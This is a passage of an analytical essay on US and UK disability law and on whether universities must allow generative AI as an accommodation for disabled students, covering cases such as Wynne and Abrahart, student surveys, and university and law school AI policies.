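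The case for deference starts with judges' lack of expertise. They aren't trained in how to teach medicine, and it's hard to see what evidence could prove that a liberal arts graduate should have studied a language. Laura Rothstein, a scholar of disability law, has called *Wynne* a sound framework. Kerri Lynn Stone, who has written on how courts handle fundamental alteration, worries that judges will reach inconsistent results if they decide for themselves, without guideposts, what is essential to an organisation. *Davis* is also a problem for Macfarlane because the case involved a college, and the Supreme Court in effect accepted the faculty's view of what mattered. She acknowledges this, but replies that the Court never announced a special rule for higher education.

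Defenders can also say that deference under *Wynne* is conditional. Tufts couldn't win until it had shown how it reached its decision, and Boston University lost the first time because nobody there had deliberated properly. Later rulings are mixed. LCW's *Court Rejects Student's Accommodation Request to Reshape Doctoral Program Requirements* describes a student who sued Vanderbilt for refusing to assign a new faculty adviser and was denied a court order. But in *Omar v. Wayne State University Board of Governors*, a case about accommodations that a law school had refused, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan declined to decide for either side without a trial.

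Macfarlane is convincing about the origins of the test, but less so about how much should change. Judges applying *Wynne* tend to conflate what a degree should teach with whether a particular rule is needed to teach or test it. A university has a strong claim to decide what its degrees should teach. Boston University's decision that its graduates should have studied a language is of this kind, and even a more sceptical judge might have accepted it. Whether Tufts needed multiple-choice questions to find out what Wynne knew is largely a factual question. The other medical school's oral version of the exam was good evidence on it, but the judges in *Wynne* deferred to Tufts on that too.

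### The British duty and its exemption

British law separates these questions more sharply. Under the Equality Act 2010, if a university's "provision, criterion or practice" puts disabled students at a substantial disadvantage, meaning one that is more than minor or trivial, the university must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. The duty is anticipatory, so before any particular student arrives, a university should consider the barriers that students with common kinds of disability will face. A student who sues must point to an adjustment that looks reasonable, and the university must then prove that it wasn't reasonable.

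The exemption is for a competence standard, which the Act defines as a standard applied to determine "whether or not a person has a particular level of competence or ability". A university never has to lower such a standard for an individual student, but it may have to change how it assesses whether the student meets it. According to guidance from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality body, a requirement to finish a test within a set time isn't a competence standard unless the test is meant to measure whether someone can do the task in that time.

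Much of the High Court of Justice's decision in *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024) depended on this distinction. Natasha Abrahart was a second-year physics student at Bristol with depression and social anxiety disorder. A compulsory module required an interview of up to 25 minutes after each laboratory experiment and ended with a group presentation at a conference in a 329-seat lecture theatre. At her first interview, in October 2017, she did not speak and scored 8 out of 20. By the end of that month, staff knew she had a mental health problem connected with the interviews. They offered support and discussed possible changes, but kept the interviews and went on marking her down. She took her own life on 30 April 2018, the day of the conference.

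Her father sued the university. In 2022 the county court found that it had discriminated against her, and awarded £50,000 in damages plus funeral expenses. Bristol appealed, arguing that the oral assessments were a competence standard because a professional scientist must be able to explain and defend results aloud. Mr Justice Linden rejected the argument in February 2024. He relied on the evidence about what the module measured:

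- The physics degree had 31 intended learning outcomes, of which one mentioned spoken presentation. The university's own documents did not assign that outcome to this module.
- The marking scheme for the experiments had 13 criteria, covering things like understanding, results and the laboratory notebook. None gave marks for speaking well.
- The lecturer in charge accepted that students had to be able to discuss their work critically, but not necessarily aloud.
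- Nothing in the course documents ruled out an interview by text or a remote presentation.

The interviews were therefore a method of finding out what students knew and understood about their experiments, and the university had a duty to consider changing them. Linden suggested that courts should ask what ability the university is measuring, which standards it uses to judge that ability, and which parts of the process are only methods of assessment. If a French oral measures fluency, the criteria for fluency are the standard and the exam is the method. The university might have to provide the questions in advance or reduce the number of people in the room, but it wouldn't have to accept less fluent French.

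Bristol also argued that it couldn't reasonably act without medical evidence and a report from its disability service. Abrahart hadn't engaged with that process, but her disability made it hard for her to talk to strangers. Linden answered that a university's regulations "are not the law" and that the process itself might have needed adjusting. He added that which steps were reasonable depends partly on what a university knew, but not on its own opinion of what was reasonable.

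The ruling has limits. Linden reviewed the county court's decision without rehearing the evidence, and he accepted that another court could have taken a different view of which adjustments were reasonable. The family's case would have been much harder if Bristol had assigned the spoken presentation outcome to the module and given marks for it. Universities can still require oral exams, but they need to know what those exams are meant to assess.

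### A request to use a chatbot for the history essay

Suppose the first-year student with dyslexia asks to use a chatbot to turn notes on serfdom into an outline, on a course whose rules forbid generative AI. The student says that the text reader and dictation program solve the reading and spelling problems, but that putting points in order on a page is still much harder for them than for their classmates. Three legal tests might apply:

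| | US law under *Wynne* | US law under *Martin* | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student has to show | A disability, and that the request is generally reasonable | The same | That the ban puts them at a substantial disadvantage, and an adjustment that looks reasonable |
| The university has to show | That the right people considered alternatives and reached a rationally justifiable conclusion | That the outline would alter something essential or give an unfair advantage | That it is protecting a competence standard, or that lifting the ban isn't a reasonable step |
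| Who decides what is essential | Mostly the university | The court | The court, on the evidence |

Students can usually document dyslexia easily, but its effect on organising an essay is less obvious than its effect on spelling. An assessment report that mentions only slow reading would support a request for the text reader but not for the outline. In both countries the student should take the report to the disability service, but a British university can't rely on the student's silence if staff already know about the difficulty.

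The university's process matters most under *Wynne*. A syllabus ban on AI written before anyone asked for an exception involves no consideration of alternatives. A lecturer who refuses by email because of that ban puts the university in roughly Westling's position, though without the prejudice. Macfarlane quotes guidance from the University of California under which the lecturer and the disability office must deliberate together. They should look for alternatives and document how and why a proposed accommodation would lower standards or substantially change the programme. For the outline, they might consider a planning session with a tutor, mind-mapping software that can't compose text, or a chatbot that asks questions without arranging the points. If they explain why one of these would work and the outline would not, a court following *Wynne* would almost certainly support them.

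A British court would look harder at the course documents. It would ask what the essay measures, and would probably treat the ban on AI as part of the method of assessment, like the word limit and the deadline. The university couldn't win just by calling the ban a competence standard, but it could argue that "constructs a coherent and well-ordered argument" is one if those words appear in the marking criteria and carry marks. The student would still have to meet that standard, and an essay that follows a chatbot's outline wouldn't show whether they had. Lifting the ban for outlining would then be an unreasonable step, however great the disadvantage. If the criteria mention only knowledge of the period and use of evidence, the student is in much the same position as Abrahart, whose university said it valued a skill but gave no marks for it.

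The marking criteria are therefore the most important fact in both countries, but others could change the result:

- If the department gives some first-years a ready-made essay plan, or lets tutors at the writing centre rearrange a student's points, it can hardly claim that unaided planning is essential.
- If earlier classes used chatbots for outlines without any objection, the ban will look less fundamental. Macfarlane makes a similar point about Boston University, which withdrew an accommodation it had granted for years.
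- If a narrower tool removes the barrier, the university has a good reason to offer that one. The student can answer that getting one accommodation doesn't prove they don't need another.

The two countries give different weight to the complaint that an exception would be unfair to the rest of the class. Under *Martin*, an unfair advantage is one of two grounds for refusal. Under the British guidance, other students' interests ordinarily matter only if the adjustment would put them at a significant disadvantage. It's hard to see how one student's outline would do that, unless the lecturer ranks the class and limits the number of top marks.

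For the other kinds of help, the law mostly matches the testing specialists' view. In either country, a university that gives no marks for spelling would struggle to justify refusing a dyslexic student a spellchecker. It would have little trouble refusing a chatbot that writes the argument of a history essay, because allowing one would be a fundamental alteration on any reading of the term. Rewriting lies in between. The university's best reason for refusing it is that rewriting can add claims that weren't in the draft, and the university should be ready to show examples.

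All of this reasoning is based on older cases. As of December 2026, no court or regulator in either country is known to have ruled on whether a university must allow generative AI as an accommodation. Some institutions have begun to plan for such requests. Teachers College at Columbia University, for example, tells students who have an approved generative AI accommodation to speak to their lecturer about it. The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* describes a recent American lawsuit involving AI and disability, but the case does not raise this question because the student denies having used AI at all.

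Universities may respond to these cases by rewriting their criteria. A history department that wants to keep chatbots out could add "plans and composes without assistance" to its learning outcomes and give it ten marks. Under *Wynne*, an American court would probably accept this if a committee had discussed it properly. A British university wouldn't have to adjust the new standard for an individual, but disabled students could still challenge it as indirect discrimination, and the university would then have to show that it was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Its case would be stronger if the department also valued unaided composition elsewhere, for instance by teaching it, than if it had simply added the criterion soon after the first request for an accommodation.

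## The view that generative AI can be an assistive technology

With no court ruling to rely on, the case for a chatbot as an accommodation rests mainly on how it helps disabled students. Supporters can point to the definition of assistive technology, which depends on how people use a tool and not on who designed it. *Exploring the role of generative AI in higher education* (Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen, 2024) quotes an American industry association's definition, which covers any equipment or software that maintains or improves what a disabled person can do. Students with learning disabilities rely on spellcheckers, which are ordinary office software, and text-to-speech spread from blind users to the general public.

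A chatbot that helps a dyslexic student write down what they know about serfdom clearly meets this definition, but so does a calculator in an arithmetic test. Supporters still have to explain which uses leave the student doing the work being assessed.

### Mediated authorship

Morgan (2026), a socio-legal researcher and law student at the University of Wolverhampton, gives the most developed explanation of this view in *Reasonable adjustments for neurodivergent students in higher education*, published in *Disability & Society*. Morgan argues that regulated use of a large language model may be a reasonable adjustment when the student's barrier is written expression rather than reasoning. In what Morgan calls mediated authorship, the student does the thinking, judging and arguing, and the tool helps put the result into writing. Morgan also proposes a "four-pillar model" for regulating that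 use, which deals with risks such as bias and data privacy.

Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* after he went blind, and nobody credits the poem to the people who wrote it down. This is a good comparison for dictation software, but it becomes weaker as a tool does more than take down words.

The argument is strongest when one considers how much effort writing takes. Webb-Davies argues in *Plot Twist* that many people with ADHD or dyslexia never lacked ideas, but found it took too much effort to turn fast-moving thoughts into sequential text. Suppose two students know equally much about serfdom and each has twelve hours for the essay. One spends ten hours on the history and two on the prose, and the other does the reverse. Their marks will differ, and if the department wants to measure their understanding of the fourteenth century, much of that difference is error. A later deadline helps the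 second student only by giving them more time to do the work that exhausts them.

Older software doesn't fully solve this problem, because most of it works on single words, reading them aloud, correcting them or predicting the next one. It can't do much with a page of good points in the wrong order. A writing tutor can help with that, but only by appointment, and some students find it hard to ask. One neurodivergent student told Pierrès and colleagues that he hadn't dared ask "real" people why he needed to move while studying, so he had asked ChatGPT.

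In Trevs Magazine's *Assistive not generative* (2026), a disabled student draws the line in much the same place as Morgan. The student used assistive AI to write the article and explains that it changes "the route from mind to page", but refuses to hand thinking, interpretation or argument to a generative model. The student's title presents "generative" as the opposite of "assistive", whereas Morgan thinks a generative tool can be assistive if the student uses it in the right way.

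### What the tools do for particular impairments

Most of the detail comes from one set of interviews and one survey. Pierrès and colleagues interviewed 33 disabled students in or around June 2023, 24 of them in German-speaking Switzerland, seven in France and two in Germany. Thirty thought ChatGPT was useful for studying, but this means little because participants had to have tried it and be interested in the subject. Their accounts of particular tasks are more informative. Twenty-six had used ChatGPT to explain or review course content, 23 described benefits for their writing, seven had it summarise reading and five had it draw up study plans.

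*The use of generative AI by students with disabilities in higher education* (Zhao, Cox and Chen, 2025) reported in detail on the survey of 124 disabled students at the University of Sheffield, conducted in February and March 2024. Fewer than 2% of the university's 7,188 registered disabled students took part. The largest groups had ADHD or a similar condition (43), a specific learning difficulty such as dyslexia (36) or a social or communication impairment such as autism (27). Ninety-six of the 124 used generative AI, mainly to summarise reading, get past a mental block, brainstorm, rewrite phrases and structure ideas.

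Dyslexic students mostly want help with spelling and wording. The dyslexic students Pierrès and colleagues interviewed said they overlook their own mistakes and struggle to learn new words. In the Sheffield survey, proofreading was the most common writing barrier, named by 30 of the 104 students who described one. A spellchecker misses many wrong words that are correctly spelled, and it can't rewrite a confusing sentence. In the clearest example of mediated authorship in either study, one respondent gives ChatGPT a sentence or paragraph, asks for a more concise version, notes what it removed or changed, and then edits the original by hand.

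Students with ADHD describe trouble starting to write and ordering their ideas. One told Pierrès and colleagues about having plenty of ideas but not knowing how to write them down. The student types the ideas into ChatGPT and adapts the basic framework it produces. A Sheffield respondent uses it to break an essay into smaller tasks and write a starting sentence, to avoid facing a blank page.

The tools seem to help less with following a plan. Three interviewees with ADHD said their difficulty was sticking to a plan, not making one, and another lost track of time while asking ChatGPT for more details. Zhao, Chen and Cox (2025), in *Exploring the affordances of generative AI in academic writing*, list time management and low motivation among the problems the tools leave unsolved. Zhu, Yu and Luo (2026), in *Scaffolding Metacognition with GenAI*, held individual design sessions of 70 to 100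 minutes with university students with ADHD to explore how generative AI could help them manage tasks.

A chatbot can explain instructions to autistic students. Four neurodivergent interviewees told Pierrès and colleagues that they sometimes don't understand what a lecturer is asking for, and one believed they could not have solved an exercise without ChatGPT's explanation. British exam rules forbid a human reader to explain instructions, but in coursework most lecturers would happily answer an email asking what "assess the significance of" means. A chatbot that explains the phrase gives the student only the help any classmate could get from the lecturer, as long as it doesn't suggest what was significant.

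Students with visual impairments face graphs without descriptions and library databases that work badly with screen readers. A chatbot can describe a chart, such as one of England's population from 1300 to 1450, but a blind student can't check the description against the chart, so mistakes are harder to catch. In 2023, interviewees also had trouble with ChatGPT's website, where some buttons had no labels and they had to scroll to find their latest question.

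These studies contain less about motor impairments, although nine interviewees said that ChatGPT reduced effort or pain. For someone who picks out letters with a switch or an eye tracker, software that expands four words into a sentence saves a great deal of work. Griffiths, Broomfield and Hrastelj (2025), in *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship*, examine the ethics of building language models into voice output communication aids, devices that speak for people who can't. If the user accepts a sentence the model proposes, it's unclear how far the words are the user's own. Exam boards didn't have to address this question in their rules for scribes because a scribe only takes dictation.

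### Small samples and self-report

The interviews and the Sheffield survey rely entirely on students' own accounts. Neither compared essays written with and without a chatbot, or checked whether an argument was still the student's own after ChatGPT had arranged it. A student whose notes ChatGPT has turned into an outline may sincerely believe that the order was theirs. The Sheffield respondents were cautious about the benefits, and agreed more readily that the tools made them efficient than that the tools improved their performance.

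The literature is also smaller than it looks, because both Zhao papers and a conference paper, *Exploring the Affordances of Generative AI in Academic Writing for Disabled Student*, analyse the same 124 responses. The questions drew on earlier interviews with students in general, and the team was still conducting follow-up interviews with disabled students when the second journal paper appeared in November 2025. The two journal papers also differ on a point central to mediated authorship. One reports that respondents did not seem worried about developing their own voice as writers, and the other reports that 85 of the 124 feared losing it. The 85 may include people who were only slightly concerned, but a defender of Morgan's argument still can't safely cite either finding.

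Other studies are smaller still. *How is GenAI used by Dyslexic, Neurodivergent and Disabled students* (Fletcher, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a report from Nottingham Trent University, found that 31% of the students surveyed had never used generative AI for study and that 45% used it at least a few times a month. Fletcher and colleagues judged both figures broadly similar to those for British students overall. By Zhao and colleagues' count, the survey had 54 respondents. *I'd Never Actually Realized How Big An Impact It Had Until Now* (Atcheson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 65 people at an American university, who valued the tools for personalising their learning and for self-advocacy, or explaining their needs to an institution. For *Rethinking Productivity with GenAI* (2025), Jamshed, Naseem and colleagues interviewed 19 neurodivergent students. These findings are also self-reported,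 mostly by people who chose to answer questions about AI.

Michigan State University's *Reframing AI in Higher Education* (2025) concluded that few studies of AI in higher education include neurodivergent students. Most of those that do are about developing tools, and the few that test effectiveness are usually not rigorous. Newer work looks more closely at what students do. Rappa, Nonis and colleagues (2026) followed three disabled teenagers using ChatGPT in an Australian secondary science class, which is too few to generalise from. EDUCAUSE's *Neurodivergent Students and Generative AI* (2026) describes a session on a study in which 100 undergraduates thought aloud as they wrote with generative AI, with particular attention to those who identified as neurodivergent. Think-aloud recordings can show whether the student or the AI decided the order of an essay's points, which a questionnaire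 can't.

Only three of the 33 students interviewed by Pierrès and colleagues could imagine ChatGPT as an accommodation in its own right, and two thought it would be unfair if they alone could use it. The researchers oppose reserving it for disabled students, partly because students would then have to disclose a disability to get it. They found that some students were using ChatGPT to make up for help they should already have had, such as a note-taker. One student with hearing aids, who couldn't make out what lecturers emphasised, used it to find the key points of a topic. Seven interviewees feared that universities or non-disabled people would conclude that disabled students no longer needed other support. That fear is reasonable, since a chatbot subscription costs far less than a human note-taker.

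### Universities that have approved generative AI

Universities have put few approvals of generative AI as an accommodation in writing. *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities* (Sidorkin, 2025), a review from California State University, Sacramento, gives Teachers College, Columbia University, as its first example because the college's model syllabus mentions students with a generative AI accommodation. Sidorkin infers that some students have one. That may be true, but the sentence is a template for lecturers to paste into a syllabus, and it doesn't specify the terms of an accommodation. Seton Hall University's *Syllabus statements* reuse the template, including nearly the same sentence under the heading "No AI Use Permitted".

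Teachers College's *Recommendations for Generative AI Use for teaching at TC* leave AI policy to each instructor and don't mention individual accommodations. But they advise instructors to allow generative AI that provides digital accessibility "as a baseline of access", as long as someone checks and edits the output. This could help a student who has never registered a disability, but it is unclear whether an AI-generated outline counts as accessibility.

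Sidorkin's other main example is the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, whose disability office introduced a note-taking program called Glean in 2022. Glean uses AI to transcribe and organise lectures, and the number of classes that needed a student note-taker fell by 85%. This is an AI accommodation, but it helps students follow lectures and does not write their coursework. Sidorkin also describes scenarios about ChatGPT that the US Education Department's Office for Civil Rights supposedly posed to schools, but cites a special-education blog for them, so they are weak evidence of the agency's position.

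The clearest terms are in Goucher College's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Agreement* (2025), a two-page form from a small American college. The accessibility office first decides whether the student has a documented disability that directly affects the ability to process language, such as dyslexia, dysgraphia or ADHD. The professor then considers, among other things:

- what the syllabus says about AI
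- how far AI would affect the learning process or the final grade
- whether it would mean a significant loss to other students' educational experience
- whether another assignment could avoid the need for it

The student and the professor agree at the start of the semester which software the student may use and for which types of assignment. For example, they may allow AI for research but not for take-home exams. The accommodation takes effect only when the student, the professor and the accessibility office have all signed.

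Goucher therefore gives the professor much more power than Harvard does. At Harvard, the disability coordinator handles such requests, while a Goucher professor who dislikes AI could presumably decline to sign. But the question about alternative assignments is the kind American courts expect a university to ask before it refuses a request. The suggested software is also more conventional than the form's title implies. Two of the four examples are a screen reader and Google's dictation tool, and ChatGPT isn't among them.

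One program can do several of these jobs, so the University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students’ Allowance Assistive Technology (AT) software* (2026) classifies the function a student is using, not the whole product. It covers programs that students commonly get through a UK government grant for disabled students, and has a category called "AI-Light" for functions such as speech recognition that generate nothing. The same program could therefore fall under one classification when a student dictates text and another when it rewrites that text. However, according to Oldham (2026), in *Disability, assistive technology and integrity double standards*, universities are investigating students for using software that the grant scheme had specifically recommended to them.

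### When putting ideas in order is the skill

Morgan thinks that a student who uses AI to organise ideas, check terminology or test reasoning is still fully involved in the thinking. Checking terminology rarely causes trouble. Testing reasoning is what a good seminar tutor does, although a chatbot that finds a gap in an argument will usually offer to fill it. Morgan's view is weakest on organising ideas, the task students with ADHD seem to want a chatbot for most. Morgan's typical student understands the material but finds it exhausting to turn thoughts into a structured argument. In a history essay, connecting the points is part of the historical work, and a structured argument may be most of what the lecturer is marking.

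Morgan responds by asking whether a requirement tests the knowledge itself or the ability to show it in one particular format, a distinction central to *Abrahart*. Sometimes the format matters, as with a clinical skill or a live performance that an examiner has to see. Where the course aims at knowledge, reasoning or understanding, insisting on a single format adds an obstacle. The adjustment is only for students whose barrier is written expression, so a student who can't work out the argument doesn't qualify for it.

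This answer is good enough for many assignments. A chemistry lab report has a fixed order of sections, so a chatbot can move a stray result out of the methods section without making any decisions about chemistry. In history, it works only if someone can separate expression from reasoning, and the two history lecturers who disagreed about outlines couldn't agree on how to do that. A diagnosis doesn't separate them either. ADHD can make it hard to keep several points in mind at once, which affects both working out an argument and writing it down.

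One could make Morgan's condition testable by having the student state the argument before using the AI tool. Suppose the student says into a dictation program that serfdom declined because labour became scarce, that lords leased out their land because they couldn't hold on to workers, and that the revolt only sped this up. The reasoning is already there, though muddled, so software that sorts it into paragraphs is helping with expression. But if the student can only list a plague, a law and a revolt, software that connects them in an outline is supplying the reasoning. A student who finds speaking difficult could type fragments or draw arrows between the points instead. The drawback is that a student who needs to see a rough order before stating the argument would get no help.

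Of the eight kinds of help listed, mediated authorship clearly covers reading the student's own draft aloud, dictation and spelling correction. It doesn't justify translating or summarising sources, because Morgan's argument is about helping students express their own ideas, and these uses help them take in other people's. Summarising was the most common use in the Sheffield survey. Anyone who wants to permit it would need another argument, such as that the course doesn't assess how well students read.

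The argument starts to fail at outlining, where it holds only if the tool arranges claims and reasons the student has already stated, and not if the tool determines how ideas connect. Rewriting comes later on the list but fits Morgan's idea better, because the student has already made the decisions and can check the new sentences against the old ones. Supplying the argument is substitution by Morgan's own reasoning, and so is most of the brainstorming the Sheffield students reported, if the ideas end up in the essay.

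A disability coordinator who accepted all this could write a letter allowing the dyslexic student to have a chatbot reorder and reword what they have already dictated, but not to ask it for points or links between them. Goucher's form can't record that arrangement because it has columns for the software and the type of assignment, but none for the kind of help.

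## The view that some assessments must exclude generative AI

A university can't tell whether a student writing an essay at home has kept to the terms for using a chatbot, even if a disability coordinator's letter sets them out exactly. Supporters of supervised assessment think the same problem now applies to every student's work and that more precise rules won't solve it. They want schools and universities to watch students do some of their assessed work without generative AI, and they would not exempt students with disabilities. Students could still use AI in other work, as in the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which separates secured assessments from those that allow AI.

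### What an unsupervised essay shows

A good take-home essay used to be fair evidence that the student could write one, because the alternatives were copying, which software often caught, or paying somebody. Chatbots have made cheating nearly free. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026) that models can write a graduate-level research paper in minutes. In July 2026 the University of Chicago Law School gave a similar reason for worrying about its own research papers. These are teachers' judgments, not test results, but they concern much harder work than a 2,000-word essay on serfdom. A lecturer who receives a good first-year essay on serfdom can't tell from it whether the student did the reading and understood the fourteenth century.

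Ofqual came to a similar view of school coursework in England during 2026. In March, its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, used his *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026* to ask exam boards for stronger measures against malpractice. In July, Dyson (2026) reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* that plans for written coursework in reformed qualifications would face "far more scrutiny". In November, Bauckham wrote in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that it is increasingly difficult to establish whether extended writing produced without supervision is entirely the student's own. He didn't think all coursework was vulnerable, but Ofqual will soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English qualifications.

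*Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Bauckham's article for Schools Week, describes how teachers check coursework for an uncharacteristic style, a sudden rise in quality or unexpected length, and then have to decide whether to report the pupil. All three signs could also appear in the work of a pupil who has just started using dictation software. A disabled student in Trevs Magazine adds that many neurodivergent students naturally write in ways that staff now take for signs of AI, and that some are tempted to write worse on purpose. Critics of supervision tend to overlook that these students don't have to prove afterwards that an answer is their own if they dictate it in an exam room, on software the university controls.

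People who never see a student's work also rely on the qualification. Bauckham reminded the boards that parents and employers expect a grade to reflect the student's own level of achievement. Suppose a history department supervises a final exam for 200 students and lets 15 of them use a chatbot because of a documented disability. All 200 degree certificates would look the same, so an employer couldn't tell which graduates were allowed to use the chatbot. The department could note the exception on the transcript, but that would reveal the graduate's disability to every employer who read it.

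Supporters of supervision can accept that 15 students in 200 hardly change what the degree means, and that nobody adds a note for extra time or a text reader. A text reader doesn't affect a student's ability to argue about the past, so the degree's promise of that ability holds for every student who used one, however many there are. A chatbot can supply the argument itself, so the promise may be false for a graduate who used one, even if it holds for the other 199. This is the distinction testing specialists make between accommodation and substitution. Supporters of supervision add that somebody has to be able to check which of the two took place.

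The University of Chicago Law School acknowledges that supervised writing also has a drawback, because it removes the sustained, independent effort over weeks that a long paper demands. The school thinks this effort too valuable to abandon, so it is keeping the substantial research paper that every student must write for the degree and adding a compulsory discussion in which the student answers a professor's questions in person. A student with Natasha Abrahart's social anxiety would face much the same barrier as she did at Bristol. Chicago has a better defence than Bristol had, because it announced the requirement on the basis that lawyers must be able to explain and defend ideas aloud.

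### The exam boards' rules on AI

British exam boards keep AI out of supervised exams but allow some use of it in coursework. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (April 2025) gives the details. The Exams Office, which supports school exams staff, lists a new edition in force from September 2026.

Under the 2025 edition, a pupil who uses AI as a source must name the tool, give the date, keep an uneditable copy of the questions and answers, and explain how they used it. Declaring AI help avoids a charge of malpractice but doesn't earn marks, because the pupil hasn't independently met the criteria for that part of the work. Pupils commit malpractice if they paraphrase a chatbot's text as their own, let it do the analysis or calculations, or acknowledge their use of AI vaguely. The penalties include disqualification and a ban on taking qualifications for several years. If a teacher has doubts before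 the pupil signs the declaration that the work is their own, the school deals with the matter itself.

The marking rule resembles JCQ's treatment of spellcheckers in GCSE History, where a candidate may use one but gives up the marks for spelling. By the same logic, a dyslexic pupil who declares that a chatbot put their paragraphs in order should lose only the credit for organisation. But history teachers usually judge organisation together with argument, so the teacher has to estimate how much the chatbot contributed, and JCQ asks for clear records where this changes the mark. The system also depends on pupils declaring their chatbot use. Those who hide it and aren't caught keep all their marks, which is one reason to prefer a supervised exam.

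In the exam room, schools must make sure that a candidate's laptop can't reach AI tools. That has become harder as companies build AI features into ordinary programs, because schools can't switch off some of those features.

### Law schools that ban AI

Berkeley's law school adopted one of the strictest American policies in May 2026. LawSites' *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) quotes the rule, which bars AI from "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing any work submitted for credit". Asking a chatbot to flag repetitive passages counts as revising, and having it correct grammar counts as editing. Students may use AI to find sources, prepare for class and tutor themselves, but never in an exam. Daily Journal's *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026) confirms that the ban covers translating written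 work into English.

Hoofnagle, a principal author of the policy, defends the ban on grammar correction by pointing to the school's experience. Its 2023 policy had allowed AI for brainstorming and grammar. According to the interview in TaxProf Blog, students accused of plagiarism would then say they had only corrected their grammar, when the correction had changed the paper, so the permission had become a "get out of jail free" card. His account is credible because the same program often corrects and rewrites, and a student may think of both as fixing the grammar.

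Instructors can depart from the rule in writing, and Hoofnagle says they don't have to justify doing so to the dean. A dyslexic student whose instructor keeps the default has to ask for a grammar checker through the accommodations process. Donald Tobin, a former dean of Maryland's law school, and Samuel Irwin, a law student there, call this cruel in JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson*. They compare spelling and grammar tools to glasses, which no student has to request, and argue that the ban penalises a weakness that will never matter in legal practice. They object to making a ban the default for every course, but not to closed-book exams without AI or to a first-year assignment that makes students struggle through their own drafts.

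Two other leading law schools have milder defaults, which their instructors can also change. The table shows the Berkeley rule alongside the University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Policy on Generative AI* (2023), as revised in autumn 2026, and Columbia Law School's *AI Policy*, in force since August 2026.

| Use of AI | Berkeley | Chicago | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar in a paper | Banned | Allowed, and not counted as AI | Allowed if disclosed |
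| Brainstorming for a paper | Banned | Allowed | Students may test arguments but not have AI do the legal analysis |
| Rewriting sentences in a paper | Banned | Counts as AI; banned if the same help from a person would be plagiarism | Alternative phrasings allowed if the student judges each one |
| Translating the student's own writing into English | Banned | No specific rule | Banned |
| Generative AI in exams | Banned | Banned | Banned, even for translation |

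Columbia Law School bans translation because it considers effective English a core competency for lawyers and uses some assignments to develop it. Testing specialists would want a ban to have this kind of justification. Students may still translate foreign primary sources. The policy doesn't mention disability, but a student's legal right to a reasonable accommodation doesn't depend on the policy mentioning it. Students have no such right simply because English is their second language.

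The case for supervised assessment doesn't support Berkeley's coursework ban well, because the ban involves no supervision. LawSites reports that Hoofnagle himself calls policing AI a "Sisyphean task", since even legal databases now show AI summaries in ordinary searches. A ban nobody can check is hardest on honest students, such as a dyslexic student who obeys it and hands in a paper full of errors while a classmate who ignores it hands in clean prose. The argument does support the law school's decision to move a number of take-home exams into supervised rooms, on software that locks the computer. It also supports Princeton's recent decision to make in-person supervision universal for the first time in 133 years.

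### Luedeman's dilemma

Generative AI has made unsupervised work unreliable, so law schools are turning to supervised exams. These cost a university more than essays, partly because of the accommodations they require. More supervised exams mean more accommodations, and more students are asking for extended time and separate rooms, which make the exams costlier and more complicated to run. The cost tempts lecturers to return to the take-home work that AI has already compromised. Richard Luedeman of the University of Baltimore calls this the AI-accommodation dilemma in an article forthcoming in the *Michigan Technology Law Review*. The article's abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Luedeman on AI and Accommodations*.

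If a lecturer replaces a take-home essay with a two-hour exam to keep out chatbots, more students may need special arrangements. The essay required few, because a slow reader could start earlier and a student who dictates could work at home. In an exam for 100 students, perhaps a dozen need extra time, some need their own room, and the student who dictates has to sit away from everyone else. Somebody has to find the rooms and invigilators, and after a year of this the lecturer may find the exam less attractive.

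Luedeman rejects two easy solutions, rationing supervised exams and granting the same accommodations almost automatically. He argues that federal law gives law schools more flexibility than they use, and recommends more faculty involvement and a separate analysis of each case. He is probably right about the law, since courts that follow *Wynne* defer to universities that consider alternatives carefully. Macfarlane, who wants courts to end that deference, would presumably see a danger in encouraging faculty to rely on it more. Administrators like automatic extra time because it is simple, whereas analyzing each case takes staff time, and the shortage of staff time is a large part of the dilemma.

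In a pilot for 2026–27, the University of Chicago Law School requires in-class exams without the internet, electronic files or apps in all nine first-year core courses. Individual lecturers in those courses therefore can't return to take-home exams, even if they are tempted to, but the pilot doesn't address the cost of in-class exams.

### Tools that do one job

Supporters of supervision can still let disabled students use software with limited functions, such as text readers. This may also reduce the cost of accommodations, since a student who listens through headphones may not need a separate room or a human reader.

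The College Board, which runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams in the United States, includes a text-to-speech reader in Bluebook, its exam app. According to *Embedded Text-to-Speech (TTS) in Bluebook*, the College Board's guide, the reader highlights text as it speaks and can read out maths, tables, graphics and the student's own answers. It works offline and is available only to students with an approved reading accommodation. Graphics need the most care, because a spoken description of a graph can give away the answer. Writers of these descriptions face the same problem as JCQ's human readers, who may count the sides of a shape but not name it.

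Dictation is available for essays on every approved device. College Board's *Recording Responses* limits it to students whose disability affects written expression, such as those with dysgraphia. This is more generous than Colorado's rule for the WIDA test. Poor handwriting or weak typing doesn't qualify unless a disabling condition causes it. School approval isn't enough; students must also apply to the College Board.

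Even an approved dictation program can be a burden under time pressure. The student in Trevs Magazine was dictating about Late Bronze Age trade when Dragon, a widely used program, turned "Silk Roads" into "Szechuan". Such a mistake matters little at home, but in an exam the candidate has to spot and correct it against the clock. Dragon also adapts to its user's voice, so a fresh copy on an exam computer will probably make more mistakes than the student's own.

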